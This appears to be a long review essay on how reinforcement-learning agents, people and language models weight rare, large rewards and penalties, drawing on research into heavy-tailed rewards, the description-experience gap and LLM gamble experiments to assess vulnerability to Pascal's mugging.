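TailRL's objective could also push an agent too far the other way, toward rare, large rewards. Suppose an agent must choose between a sure reward of 1 and a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000, which is worth 0.001 on average. If it fully maximized J, with rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, it would take the gamble about 99.9% of the time. The logarithm turns the odds of winning into a constant that the agent's choice cannot affect, so the size of the prize decides. Ramasubramanian and colleagues designed the method for tasks in which the reward depends on the agent's output and not on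 luck, so this calculation falls outside its intended use. The practical version is also much less extreme. With 16 attempts per group, no success can get more than 16 times its ordinary weight, so the gamble would count as worth at most 0.016, and the agent would take the sure reward. A prize that never appears in any group gets no weight.

### Rewards with extreme outliers

Some researchers have made the rewards themselves extreme. They usually measure how extreme the rewards are by the tail index, which describes how quickly the probability of a reward falls as its size grows. With a tail index of 1.4, a reward ten times as large is about 25 times as rare. If the index is 2 or less, the variance is infinite. If it is 1 or less and the rewards are extreme in only one direction, the average is infinite too.

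Cayci and Eryilmaz found that temporal-difference learning, the ordinary method of predicting returns, failed to converge in a 64-state simulation with a tail index of 1.4. It also failed in two 256-state simulations with a tail index of 1.2. One of these moved between states at random, and the other, which they ran 1,000 times, moved mostly between neighbouring states on a circle. Their robust variant converged in all three simulations. They gave both methods the same states and rewards, so differences in the random draws do not explain the results.

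Zhuang and Sui used an even heavier tail, with an index of 1.1, and tested whether agents could still learn to act well. In two small tasks, which they ran 30 times each, ordinary Q-learning and a Bayesian method earned more at first but settled on poor policies. Versions designed for heavy tails, including one that sets extreme rewards to zero, kept exploring and found better policies.

They also trained a DQN to drive an underpowered car up a hill, adding noise with the same tail index to its rewards. Over 24 runs, a DQN with unmodified rewards and one that clipped every reward to between −5 and 5 both got stuck in a poor policy. Their Heavy-DQN, which raises its reward cut-off as it gains experience with similar situations, quickly came close to the best possible policy.

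A mugging requires that a reward's contribution to the average stop falling as rewards get larger and rarer, which happens at a tail index of 1. These experiments come near that boundary. At an index of 1.1, a reward ten times as large is about 12.6 times as rare, so its contribution falls by only about a fifth. If rewards start at 1 and have exactly this tail, a tenth of their average comes from rewards above 10 billion, which occur about once in 100 billion draws.

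In the experiments, however, the extreme rewards were pure noise around a modest average, so an agent lost nothing by ignoring them. The success of the cut-offs shows only that ignoring rare, enormous rewards helps when they carry no information about which action is best.

### Rare penalties

Ignoring outliers can be dangerous when they are losses. In *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots that occasionally received a large penalty for risky behaviour. A running robot, for example, had a 5% chance of losing 50 points at each step in which it exceeded a certain speed.

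Their method, EVAC, uses a theorem about extremes. Under fairly general conditions, the amounts by which a random quantity exceeds a high threshold follow approximately one family of curves, called the generalized Pareto distribution. The probability of an excess greater than x is

P(excess > x) = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ the heaviness of the tail. EVAC fits this curve to the worst 4% of the returns it predicts and uses the curve in place of the few bad outcomes it has sampled. It then trains the robot to improve the average of its worst returns.

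Somavaji NS and colleagues compared EVAC with three other risk-averse methods, using five trained agents for each result. The running robot exceeded the speed limit on 2.87% of steps under EVAC, compared with 16.55% to 41.3% under the other methods. For a hopping robot, the figures were 3.68% under EVAC and 11.14% to 56.2% under the others. In a navigation task where hazardous areas brought a penalty only 3% of the time, EVAC's agents spent 2.62% of their time in hazards, while the other methods' agents spent at least 12.86%.

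This caution sometimes reduced rewards. A walking robot earned about 173 points when trained with EVAC. It earned 588 when trained with the best of the other methods, but it entered the risky region far more often.

Unlike the other agents in these experiments, EVAC explicitly estimates outcomes beyond those it has met. If ξ is zero or more, the curve gives some probability to losses of every size, and if ξ is 1 or more, the average loss is infinite. An agent that extrapolated in this way could in principle take account of disasters that no episode had contained.

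Averaging over the worst outcomes also gives such a disaster more weight. Suppose an agent judges each action by the average of its worst 5% of outcomes, the measure the researchers used to score their agents, and its estimate includes a disaster with probability 10^-20. The disaster then counts twenty times as much as it would for an agent maximizing expected return. This caution protects a robot from rare penalties, but it would make an agent easier to threaten.

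### Adjusting an agent's attitude to risk

Earlier work from the AI company DeepMind showed that small changes to training can set how an agent responds to risk. Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, changed the rule that moves an estimate v towards each new result x:

v ← v + 2α × (x − v) / (1 + e^(−β(x − v)))

Here α is the step size. If β is 0, this is the ordinary update. A positive β gives more weight to results that are better than expected, and a negative β to results that are worse. The researchers ran the rule on 4,000 random numbers from a normal distribution, ten times for each of five values of β. The estimates settled at the mean plus β/2 times the variance, as the theory predicted. With numbers from a uniform distribution, the estimates missed the theoretical value but still rose with β.

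Agents with identical experience would value the billion-point gamble completely differently depending on β. With β at 0, about 175 blanks cancel the effect of a first win on the estimate. With β at 1, the win raises the estimate twice as far, and the blanks then have practically no effect, because the rule gives almost no weight to outcomes that fall so far short of the estimate. The agent would keep gambling indefinitely. With β at −1, the rule gives no weight to the win, and the estimate stays near 0.

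In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) changed the agent's experience rather than its update rule. They used meta-trained agents, which have a memory and train on many related tasks so that they learn to adapt to a new task within a single episode. The best policy under this training behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent that maximizes its expected return, with the mixture of training tasks as its prior. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that the agent need not compute these probabilities internally. In the terms used here, it is an as-if expected-utility maximizer. Because its prior comes from its training tasks, training does not encourage it to assign any probability to a world unlike all of them.

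The researchers trained the agents to seek or avoid risk by changing which states followed their actions. At each step, the simulator drew several possible next states and favoured either those the agent valued more, which taught it to seek risk, or those it valued less, which taught it caution. If the simulator drew two states and always kept the one the agent valued more, a one-in-a-million win would come up almost twice as often. The agents became sensitive to risk as intended.

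The researchers also trained agents to recognize situations with unknown odds. They trained several networks separately on the same familiar tasks, so that the networks agreed on those tasks but tended to disagree about anything new. Another policy, given only the networks' estimates, learned what to do when they disagreed. It became cautious in unfamiliar situations if the unfamiliar cases in its own training had brought poor rewards, and bold if they had brought good ones. The researchers also mention a simpler option, an agent that stops acting when the uncertainty is too great. This is close to the system suggested in the debate over completeness, which does nothing in unfamiliar situations and so would not pay the mugger.

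### The distance to a mugging

The rarest deliberately created events in these experiments had probabilities of around 10^-4, such as a starting model that solved a maze on 0.01% of its attempts or a switch that appeared in 1 of 23,000 decisions. The deliberate penalties occurred 3% to 10% of the time. The stakes were small, usually a reward of 1, a program several times faster or a loss of 50 points. Only the heavy-tailed noise had no upper limit, and agents could not choose to pursue it as a payoff.

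A mugging with a probability of 10^-20 and a payoff of 10^30 is about 16 orders of magnitude less likely than the rarest of these events. If the rule of 35 successful groups held at that probability, an action that won in one group out of 10^20 would need 3.5 × 10^21 groups for an even chance of being learned. The puzzle experiment's ordinary runs had at most 25,600. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that their fitted rule did not predict results well even for some small changes to the training method, so the exact figure is unreliable, but no plausible correction would make the required number of groups feasible. Agents should therefore neglect a mugging's payoff as they do other rarely sampled payoffs, and TailRL would not prevent this, because it can amplify only the successes that occur.

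The learned habits might also carry over to new situations. The puzzle-solving model applied its switching rule to an obstacle where it had never tried the rule, probably because all the obstacles followed the same pattern. Similarly, an agent that has learned to accept small losses to avoid rare penalties could come to treat a mugger's threat as one more penalty to avoid, while an agent that has learned to refuse fraudsters could dismiss the threat. The experiments with puzzles, mazes and robots cannot distinguish these possibilities, because those agents learned the odds only by trial and never received a promise or a threat.

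## How people choose from stated odds and from experience

People learn about risks both from experience and from what others tell them, and psychologists have measured how much the difference affects their choices. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) illustrates this with parents and doctors. Parents may read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after a childhood vaccine. Doctors know the same figure, but few have ever seen such a case. If people who read about a risk give it more weight, the two groups may disagree about whether to vaccinate. Psychologists call the difference between choices based on described risks and choices based on experienced ones the description-experience gap.

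### Four ways to present a gamble

A researcher can present a choice between $3 for certain and an 80% chance of $4 in several ways:

- In a description, people read the prizes and the odds and then choose once.
- In the sampling design, people see two unlabelled buttons. Each press shows a randomly drawn outcome and pays nothing. They press as often as they like, then make one choice for real money.
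- With partial feedback, every press counts for money and shows only its own outcome, so people must learn and earn at the same time.
- With full feedback, every press also shows what the other button would have paid.

Barron and Erev (2003) used partial feedback in *Small feedback-based decisions and their limited correspondence to description-based decisions*. A note on that paper by Blavatskyy (2003) reports the results as averages over 48 people and 400 trials. People chose an 80% chance of 4 over a sure 3 in 63% of cases. When Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described such a gamble to people in 1979, only 20% took it. Barron and Erev's participants also chose a sure 3 over a 10% chance of 32 in 72% of cases, although the gamble pays 3.2 on average. When the amounts were losses, they chose the gamble in 60% of cases. In all three problems, they chose as if they gave the less likely outcome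 less weight than its probability warranted.

Blavatskyy points out that a simple rule predicts these majorities: choose the option more likely to pay more, and ignore how much more. Someone who followed this rule would never pay the mugger, because keeping the money almost always turns out better, whatever the prize.

Barron and Erev's participants, unlike Kahneman and Tversky's, learned by experience and chose many times. Hertwig and colleagues separated these two differences with the sampling design, in which people learn by experience but choose only once. They gave 100 students in Haifa three problems each from a set of six. Half the students read descriptions and the other half sampled. Each point was worth two cents. The table shows how many students chose the option with the higher average payoff.

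| Higher average | Lower average | Chose higher, from description | Chose higher, from experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 | 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of 4 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 44% |
| lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of 32 | 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of 32 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 12% |

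The two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average. In every problem, the students who sampled chose as if they gave the rare outcome less weight than did the students who read about it.

Later studies found a smaller gap. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled 80 data sets from the sampling design, with 45,239 choices from experience by 4,400 people, and compared them with 31,353 choices from description by 2,208 people. The gap was 9.7 or 13.4 points, depending on the measure. It was about 20 points when one option was a sure thing and 7.5 points when both were risky. With a sure option available, the gap also grew as the rare outcome became rarer. Pascal's mugging includes a sure option, which is to keep the wallet.

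### How people weight stated odds

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, the most influential account of choices from description, keeps the multiplication in expected utility but replaces each probability with a decision weight. Researchers infer these weights from choices, so a person need not believe that the event is as likely as its weight suggests. In the 1992 version of the theory, a gain with probability p gets the weight

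w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

with γ at about 0.61 for the median participant. A 2.5% chance then counts as about 9%, a 10% chance as 19%, and an 80% chance as only 61%. The value of a gain x is x^0.88, so the 80% chance of 4 is worth about 2.1 and the sure 3 about 2.6. Most of Hertwig and colleagues' readers did take the sure 3. Overweighting small probabilities can also explain why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

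Applied literally, this formula makes an agent easier to mug. For tiny probabilities the weight is close to p^0.61, so a credence of 10^-20 gets a weight of about 6 × 10^-13, some 63 million times too much. The value function reduces a prize of 10^30 lives to 2.5 × 10^26, but this doesn't offset the overweighting. The offer is therefore worth about 1.6 × 10^14, compared with an expected value of 10^10. Each time the mugger makes the prize ten times larger and ten times less likely, the expected value stays the same but the value under prospect theory nearly doubles.

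### Why experience hides rare outcomes

The simplest cause of underweighting is that people stop sampling early. In Hertwig and colleagues' study, students made a median of 15 draws per problem. In one problem, a button paid 32 with a probability of 10%, and students drew from it a median of seven times. The chance of missing a 10% event in seven draws is 0.9^7, or 48%. Eighteen of the 25 students who faced that problem never saw the 32.

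Small samples are also more likely to contain too few rare events than too many. If 1,000 people each press a button 20 times, and each press has a 10% chance of producing a rare event, about 392 will see the event once or never and 323 will see it three or more times. The students' choices followed what they had seen. They chose an option with a rare prize 23% of the time if the prize had come up less often than its odds implied, and 58% of the time otherwise.

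Wulff and colleagues found a median of 20 draws across the studies that let people decide when to stop. In 36% of trials, people missed at least one possible outcome. People may stop so early partly because small samples make the options look more different than they are, so the choice seems easy. The relative difference between the two options' average payoffs was about 40% in people's own samples, compared with 19% in the described problems.

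Recency, the tendency to give later outcomes more weight, would make the effective sample smaller still. When Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws in half, the average payoffs in the later half predicted 75% of choices, compared with 59% for the earlier half. But Wulff and colleagues found recency only in studies where people chose when to stop drawing, not in those where the experimenter fixed the number of draws. This difference is hard to explain by fading memory. They suggest that people may stop because of what they have just seen.

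With partial feedback, a run of bad luck can also make a learner stop sampling an option. Denrell and March (2001) called this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. Suppose an option wins 3 or loses 2 with equal odds, while the alternative always pays 0. A learner keeps choosing the risky option until its average there falls below zero, then abandons it for good. Half of all learners quit after the first try, and about three-quarters quit eventually, although the risky option pays more on average. Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that such learners correct their overestimates, because they keep trying options they think are good, but don't correct their underestimates, because they stop trying options they think are bad.

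The effect cannot explain all of the underweighting, because people still neglect rare outcomes when full feedback shows them the results of options they avoid. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025), 110 people each did one of four tasks with full feedback over 100 trials. In one task, people could take 0 or a gamble that won 1 nine times in ten and otherwise lost 10. They gambled on 71% of trials, although they lost an average of 0.1 each time they did. When the gamble lost 1 nine times in ten and otherwise won 10, they took it on only 28% of trials. They were least sensitive to a rare outcome three trials after it happened, and then their sensitivity rose again.

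### Sampling error or weighting

Hertwig and colleagues concluded that choices from description and from experience need two different theories. Fox and Hadar (2006) argued in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory* that this was premature. If 100 people each draw eight times from the option with a 2.5% chance of 32, about 82 will see only zeros. If they then choose the other option, we can't infer how they weight a 2.5% chance, because they don't know that 32 is possible.

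Fox and Hadar reanalysed the original data and found that most choices agreed with prospect theory once they replaced the true odds with the frequencies each student had seen. They then repeated the experiment with 46 students and also asked them to estimate the odds. The estimates closely tracked the frequencies the students had seen (median correlation 0.97). Prospect theory correctly predicted 40% of choices from the true odds and 63% from the students' estimates. Barron and Ursino (2013) replied in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that sampling error does not fully explain why people underweight rare events.

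The pooled data support parts of both positions. Wulff and colleagues rank small samples as the largest cause of the gap, but a gap averaging 14.8 points remained when researchers reduced or removed sampling error, for example by making people draw 100 times or by describing to one person the frequencies that another had sampled. Some of these methods create other problems. If the first person never saw the rare prize, the second may face a trivial choice between 0 for certain and 3 for certain. Wulff and colleagues therefore also selected 3,681 ordinary trials in which people happened to see an outcome about as often as its true odds implied. The gap remained in five of the six problems with enough data to check.

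Research on how people weight the frequencies they experience is inconclusive. Of 32 analyses that Wulff and colleagues list, 14 found that people overweight rare events, 12 found that they underweight them, and the rest were in between or unclear. Wulff and colleagues' own estimates, which they advise treating with caution, suggest that the weights are roughly undistorted when one option is certain and that people overweight rare events when both options are risky.

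People may not use probabilities at all when they choose from experience. They could instead average the payoffs they drew from each option. In the typical data set, 66% of choices went to the option with the higher average payoff in the person's own draws, or 89% when the person had missed a possible outcome. In choices from description, only 55% went to the option with the higher expected value. Choosing by averages looks like expected-value maximization, but it gives no way to use a probability that a stranger states.

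### What this predicts for trained agents

Reinforcement learning resembles the partial-feedback design because the agent usually sees the reward only for the action it took. The policy-gradient agent showed something close to the hot stove effect when it stopped gambling before it ever saw the billion-point prize. By this comparison, agents should neglect rare rewards that they could have found in training, as they did in the puzzle and maze experiments.

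A language model's prompt is more like a description, since it can state a prize and its odds. If models have absorbed the human pattern from their training text, they might overweight small stated odds and so overvalue a mugger's offer. The same model could then neglect a one-in-a-million reward in training and overvalue one that somebody promises it. A prompt can also list past outcomes, in effect a small sample that someone else has drawn. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tests language models on such lists, each 20 or 100 payoffs long.

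A deployed model has its training as well as the description it reads, so it differs somewhat from a person who only reads the odds. When people have both a description and experience, experience can quickly outweigh the description. Given repeated choices between a sure loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, with the odds stated, people tend to prefer the sure loss at first but switch to the gamble after fewer than five rounds of feedback. By analogy, training against fraud might lead a model to ignore the mugger even if it would otherwise overweight the stated odds.

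Every description in these experiments also gave odds that the experimenter honoured, whereas a mugger states only a prize and leaves the listener to judge whether he will deliver it. Fox and Hadar follow a two-stage model in which people first judge a probability and then weight it as prospect theory describes. In this model, a listener who judges the mugger's chance of delivering to be exactly zero gives it no weight, so overweighting small odds helps the mugger only if the listener, like Bostrom's Pascal, first judges that chance to be above zero.

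### Where the comparison breaks

People in these studies typically drew about 20 times, while agents in training may act millions of times. A person who draws 20 times has a 12% chance of never seeing an outcome with a 10% probability. An agent that took a gamble a million times would almost certainly see a one-in-a-thousand prize, but would still have a 37% chance of missing a one-in-a-million prize. Agents can therefore often see outcomes that people would rarely see, but neither would realistically see an event with a probability of 10^-20.

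Agents also combine their experience differently from people. If developers compute an update from a whole batch of episodes, every episode counts equally, so there is no recency within the batch. Developers also usually decide how long training lasts, whereas people showed recency only when they chose when to stop. Averaging over a batch does not remove the hot stove effect, however, because the policy still determines which actions the next batch contains.

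Experimenters try to start participants with no knowledge of the options. In *The Future of Decisions From Experience*, Olschewski et al. (2023) describe the usual task as a simplified one, in which people choose repeatedly between two options based on numerical feedback. A language model, by contrast, starts with what it absorbed from text, such as lottery odds and warnings about fraud. That text includes both stated odds, like those in a vaccine leaflet for parents, and accounts of experience, like doctors' recollections. The human studies don't show how a learner would combine the two.

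The human studies also tested probabilities and prizes far less extreme than a mugger's. The rarest event in Hertwig and colleagues' problems had a probability of 2.5%, and the largest prize was worth 64 cents. In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky found that 72% of people preferred a one-in-a-thousand chance of 5,000 to a sure 5. The mugger's 10^-20 is 17 orders of magnitude smaller than that chance. Kahneman and Tversky also cautioned that people either ignore extremely unlikely events or overweight them, so the weighting curve is unreliable near zero. Anyone who extends the 1992 formula to the mugger is assuming that people overweight such events rather than ignore them.

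## Language models choosing from stated odds and from outcome histories

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues reported how 20 language models chose between the same gambles when the prompt stated the odds and when it listed past outcomes. They compared the models with 360 people in the United States and with a risk-neutral maximizer, a hypothetical agent that always takes the option with the higher expected payoff.

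### Three pairs of gambles

The study rests on three choices:

- a 33% chance of 100, or a 34% chance of 96
- an 80% chance of 5,000, or 3,500 for certain
- a 10% chance of 7, or a 20% chance of 4

The maximizer takes the 33% chance of 100 (worth 33 on average, against 32.64 for the alternative), the 80% chance of 5,000 (4,000 against 3,500) and the 20% chance of 4 (0.8 against 0.7). Ge and colleagues also presented each pair as losses, which reverses the better choice. In the history format, the prompt listed 20 or 100 payoffs drawn at random from each option instead of giving the odds. The researchers varied the order of the options and asked for the choice alone, with a one-sentence explanation, or with a short mathematical explanation. That made 324 questions per model, each asked ten times.

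Ge and colleagues compared each pair of choosers by correlating their choice rates across all the questions. A correlation of 1 means the rates rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Among the leading commercial models, three reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro) had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the maximizer. Four models that the researchers call conversational (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) had correlations below 0.5. Conversational models often changed their answers when the researchers swapped the options or turned gains into losses, while reasoning models rarely did.

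Neither group chose much like people. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with the maximizer's, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value.

### The gap between odds and histories

All seven of these models chose less like the maximizer, and more like people, when they saw outcome histories instead of stated odds. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini-2.5-Pro, and very large for the conversational models. People, by contrast, chose more like the maximizer when they saw histories.

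Some reasoning models show a larger gap, however. Nearly all models with public weights, including those trained to reason, moved sharply away from the choices of an expected-utility maximizer when given outcome histories.

Two causes of the gap in humans do not apply to the models. They could not stop sampling too early, because the researchers fixed the length of each list, and they could not abandon an option after bad luck. Limited memory is also an unlikely cause, because a list of 100 payoffs is a tiny part of the text these models can read at once, and many of them chose more like the maximizer when given 100 payoffs than when given 20. But a short list can still mislead them, because it may not include the rare prize.

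Ge and colleagues also fitted a version of prospect theory to the choices. In this version, a payoff x has a value of x^σ, and its probability is weighted with the same curve as in the 1992 theory. A γ below 1 means that small probabilities are overweighted, and a γ of 1 means no distortion. Another parameter, β, measures how consistently the model chooses the option with the higher value. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at the study's maximum of 1,000 the model almost always chooses that option. The table shows γ and the β for gains.

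| | γ, odds | γ, histories | β, odds | β, histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 1,000 | 460 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 832 | 1,000 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.84 | 0.99 | 815 | 147 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 221 | 4.81 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.82 | 0.72 | 181 | 11 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.89 | 0.82 | 27 | 2.61 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.17 | 0.74 | 205 | 0.01 |
| People | 0.79 | 0.92 | 96 | 7 |

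Taken at face value, the results show that the reasoning models slightly overweight small stated probabilities, treating a 10% chance as about 14%, and treat experienced frequencies accurately. The clearest difference between the groups is that the conversational models' choices became much noisier when they saw outcome histories.

The values of γ are much less reliable than they look. For GPT-5.1 with stated odds, the fit gives a σ of 0.87 and a γ of 0.81, both outside the study's 95% intervals of 1.28 to 1.35 for σ and 1.14 to 1.22 for γ. An alternative fit gives 1.33 and 1.16. Both pairs predict the same choice in all three gambles, as does setting σ and γ to 1. Three gambles are too few to distinguish a model that overweights small probabilities from one that underweights them.

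Extending the curves to a mugging makes the differences enormous. Suppose the credence is 10^-20, the payoff is 10^30 lives and the mugger wants a payment worth a thousandth of a life. With a σ of 0.87 and a γ of 0.81, paying is better by a factor of about three trillion. With GPT-4.1's fitted values (a σ of 0.79 and a γ of 2.17), refusing is better by an even larger factor, although other values within GPT-4.1's reported intervals would make paying better. The fits therefore provide no evidence about how either model would respond to the mugger.

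### What in training makes the difference

To find the source of the split, Ge and colleagues compared models from the same family with and without training in mathematical reasoning. In each of three pairs, the trained version chose far more like the maximizer when the prompt stated the odds. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a conversational model, had a β of 57 for gains and 0.01 for losses, so its choices between losses were close to random. The mathematical version had a β of 1,000 for gains and 403 for losses. The thinking versions of Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B were also more decisive than their conversational counterparts.

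The benefit carried over less reliably to outcome histories. With histories, Qwen2.5's mathematical version had a β of only 7 for gains and 0.82 for losses, while Qwen3-30B's thinking version still had values of 668 and 585. A model that has learned to multiply a stated probability by a payoff evidently won't necessarily average a list of payoffs before choosing.

Olmo-3's developers published versions of the model from successive stages of training. They first trained it to imitate example answers, then to favour better answers over worse ones, and finally with reinforcement learning. After the first stage, the 7-billion-weight thinking model chose almost exactly like the maximizer when given stated odds. When given outcome histories, it became decisive only after the second stage, when its β for gains rose from 22 to 1,000. Ge and colleagues see no systematic effect of the later stages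 and suspect that the example answers cause most of the split.

If they are right, training on expected reward did not produce this behaviour. The model could have picked up the habit of multiplying and adding from worked solutions. Other training can weaken the habit. The conversational Olmo-3-7B started from the thinking model's first stage, and its β for gains fell from 1,000 to 309 after its own training on example answers. But the two sets of examples may differ in more than their mathematics, for instance in how much reasoning they show before an answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

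### A hundred rounds with feedback

In March 2025, Horowitz and Plonsky, whose human results on rare events appear in the previous section, gave their four tasks to two language models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini-1.5 Flash. Each simulated player chose between options A and B 100 times with full feedback and had to answer with a single letter. The prompt did not state the options' possible payoffs. In the chat format, earlier rounds remained in the conversation. In the list format, every new prompt also included the full record of choices and payoffs. There were 40 simulated players for each combination of model, format and task.

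The table shows how often each group chose the option named first in each row.

| Task | Gemini, list | Gemini, chat | GPT, list | GPT, chat | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win 1 (90%) or lose 10, against 0 | 74% | 85% | 90% | 82% | 71% |
| Lose 1 (90%) or win 10, against 0 | 16% | 14% | 33% | 49% | 28% |
| 8 or 0, against 6 or 0, both paying in the same rounds | 96% | 67% | 77% | 59% | 91% |
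| 9 or 0, against 6 or 0, paying in opposite rounds | 61% | 50% | 53% | 51% | 65% |

The gamble with the rare loss of 10 has an expected value of −0.1, and the gamble with the rare win of 10 has an expected value of 0.1. Like people, both models usually took the first and avoided the second, as if they underweighted the rare event. The effect was stronger in the models than in people in six of the eight comparisons.

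But the models' behaviour had a different cause. Horowitz and Plonsky compared every choice with the predictions of three simple rules. Averaged over the tasks, a rule that picks whichever option paid more in the latest round matched 78% to 91% of the models' choices and 67% of people's. A rule that picks the option with the best average so far matched 51% to 67% of the models' choices and 65% of people's.

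A player who picks whichever option did better in the last round will appear to underweight rare losses. The gamble with the rare loss of 10 does better in 90% of rounds, so this player takes it about 90% of the time without assigning any weight to the loss. The models avoided the gamble right after such a loss, but one round later they chose almost as if it had never happened.

The 49% for GPT-4o mini in the chat format comes from a slightly different pattern. In that task, 92% of its choices matched a rule that stays with an option after a positive payoff and switches otherwise. The safe option always paid 0 and the gamble usually paid −1, so the model mostly alternated between the two. This alternation, rather than learning which option was better, led it to choose the better option more often than people did.

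Showing the complete record of payoffs in every prompt helped only a little, although a model could have found the better option by averaging them. Gemini did learn to favour the better option with this record in the tasks without rare events. Horowitz and Plonsky suggest that predicting the next word trains a model to attend mostly to recent text. They did not test this explanation, and they ask for new tests as models change. Their result covers only two small models from 2024, and there appears to be no direct replication with newer ones.

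### What the two designs measure

Ge and colleagues tested how a model uses a finished record that it reads once, while Horowitz and Plonsky tested how a model reacts as outcomes arrive, when the record also contains its own choices. A model that picks whichever option won last would do badly in either design, but the habit is visible only in the repeated choices, which show what the model does one, two or three rounds after a rare event.

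Horowitz and Plonsky also limited models to one letter per answer, whereas the reasoning models in the other study could work through the numbers first. The gap between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.1 could therefore reflect the model, the chance to reason or the repeated format. Testing GPT-5.1 on the 100 rounds, with and without reasoning, would help to separate these explanations.

Neither experiment changed the models' weights, so neither shows what a model would learn from rare rewards in training.

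### Whether the models really calculate

Language models' close agreement with a payoff maximizer on stated odds is the finding hardest to reconcile with the view that trained networks use only heuristics. But Ge and colleagues' three pairs of options are weaker evidence of maximizing than the correlations suggest, because a heuristic that Blavatskyy applied to people's choices, picking the option more likely to pay more, gives the same answers. If the draws are independent, a 20% chance of 4 beats a 10% chance of 7 in 18% of cases and loses to it in 10%, so the heuristic and the maximizer both pick the 20% chance. They also agree on the other two pairs and on all three pairs of losses.

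Other studies do separate the heuristic from expected-value maximization. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) varied the sure amount, the prize and its probability. One of their example questions offers a choice between a sure $5 and a 10% chance of $100. The heuristic picks the $5, but the gamble has the higher expected value. With reasoning enabled, the small model Qwen3-4B switched from the sure amount to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value became larger. The model's fitted probability weights were nearly undistorted, and it valued gains almost in proportion to their size.

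Mikaelson and colleagues offered models a choice between a coin flip for 20 tokens and sure amounts from 5 to 15. The coin flip pays more than any of these amounts half the time, so the heuristic gives no reason to switch at any particular point. Averaged over several ways of asking, GPT-4.1 valued the coin flip at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. With whole-number offers, 9.49 counts as complete risk neutrality. The models' built-in extended reasoning was off, so this behaviour does not require a long private chain of thought.

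Older models could also calculate expected value. Mikaelson and colleagues had other language models review 13,538 replies in which an older or newer model chose the option with the lower expected value. For most of the models that wrote these replies, at least 93% of the replies stated an expected value, and the figures were rarely wrong. Older models more often chose against the figures because of the story around the gamble. Among replies that followed expected value, the share that never discussed the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

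Claude Opus 5 is an exception among the newer models. Asked to invest teachers' pensions, it worked out that the riskier fund had the higher average return but chose the safer one because the pensions had to be paid whatever happened. A model can therefore write out the calculation without following it. Mikaelson and colleagues caution, though, that a model's written reasons may not be what caused its choice.

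A model that writes out each payoff times its probability, adds the products and picks the option with the larger total does what an explicit expected-utility maximizer does. But the prompt supplies the outcomes, probabilities and payoffs, and the model mostly treats the payoffs as utilities. It could be applying a procedure for questions that look like textbook lotteries. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) finds that choices only roughly follow expected value. Prospect theory described eight of nine models best, partly because those models preferred the sure option when the expected values were equal.

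Simple changes to the prompt can also stop a model from choosing by expected value. In Tak and colleagues' tests, prompting Qwen3-4B to feel fear made it refuse nearly every gamble, while anger made it gamble even when the expected value was lower. Without an emotional prompt, it still strongly preferred a known 50% chance to an unknown chance with a matched expected value. A stranger who threatens a massacre introduces both fear and unknown odds. The fear could make a model pay for safety or refuse to deal with the stranger at all, and choices between a sum of money and a lottery ticket don't show which it would do.

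The probabilities in these experiments were much higher than those in Pascal's mugging. The lowest stated odds in Ge and colleagues' study were 10%, Horowitz and Plonsky's rare events happened in 10% of rounds, and Mikaelson and colleagues used only even chances. A model that multiplied payoffs by probabilities but ignored any outcome less likely than 1% would have made the same choices in all three studies as one that counted every outcome.

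## Language models offered large or unlimited payoffs

The St. Petersburg game, unlike the gambles in those experiments, offers ever larger prizes at ever smaller odds. An agent that maximized expected money would pay any price to play it.

### A game with no fair price

The player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. Heads on the first toss wins $2, heads on the second wins $4, heads on the third wins $8, and the prize keeps doubling with each tail. The first head comes on toss n with probability 1/2ⁿ and then pays 2ⁿ dollars, so every possible length of the game adds exactly one dollar to the expected winnings:

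½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum is infinite, yet people offer only small amounts to play. Half of all games pay just $2.

Daniel Bernoulli's eighteenth-century solution was that an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, a person with $1,000 should pay at most about $11 to play, and a millionaire about $21. Another explanation is that nobody could pay the largest prizes. If the casino has only $1 billion, the game's expected value is about $31.

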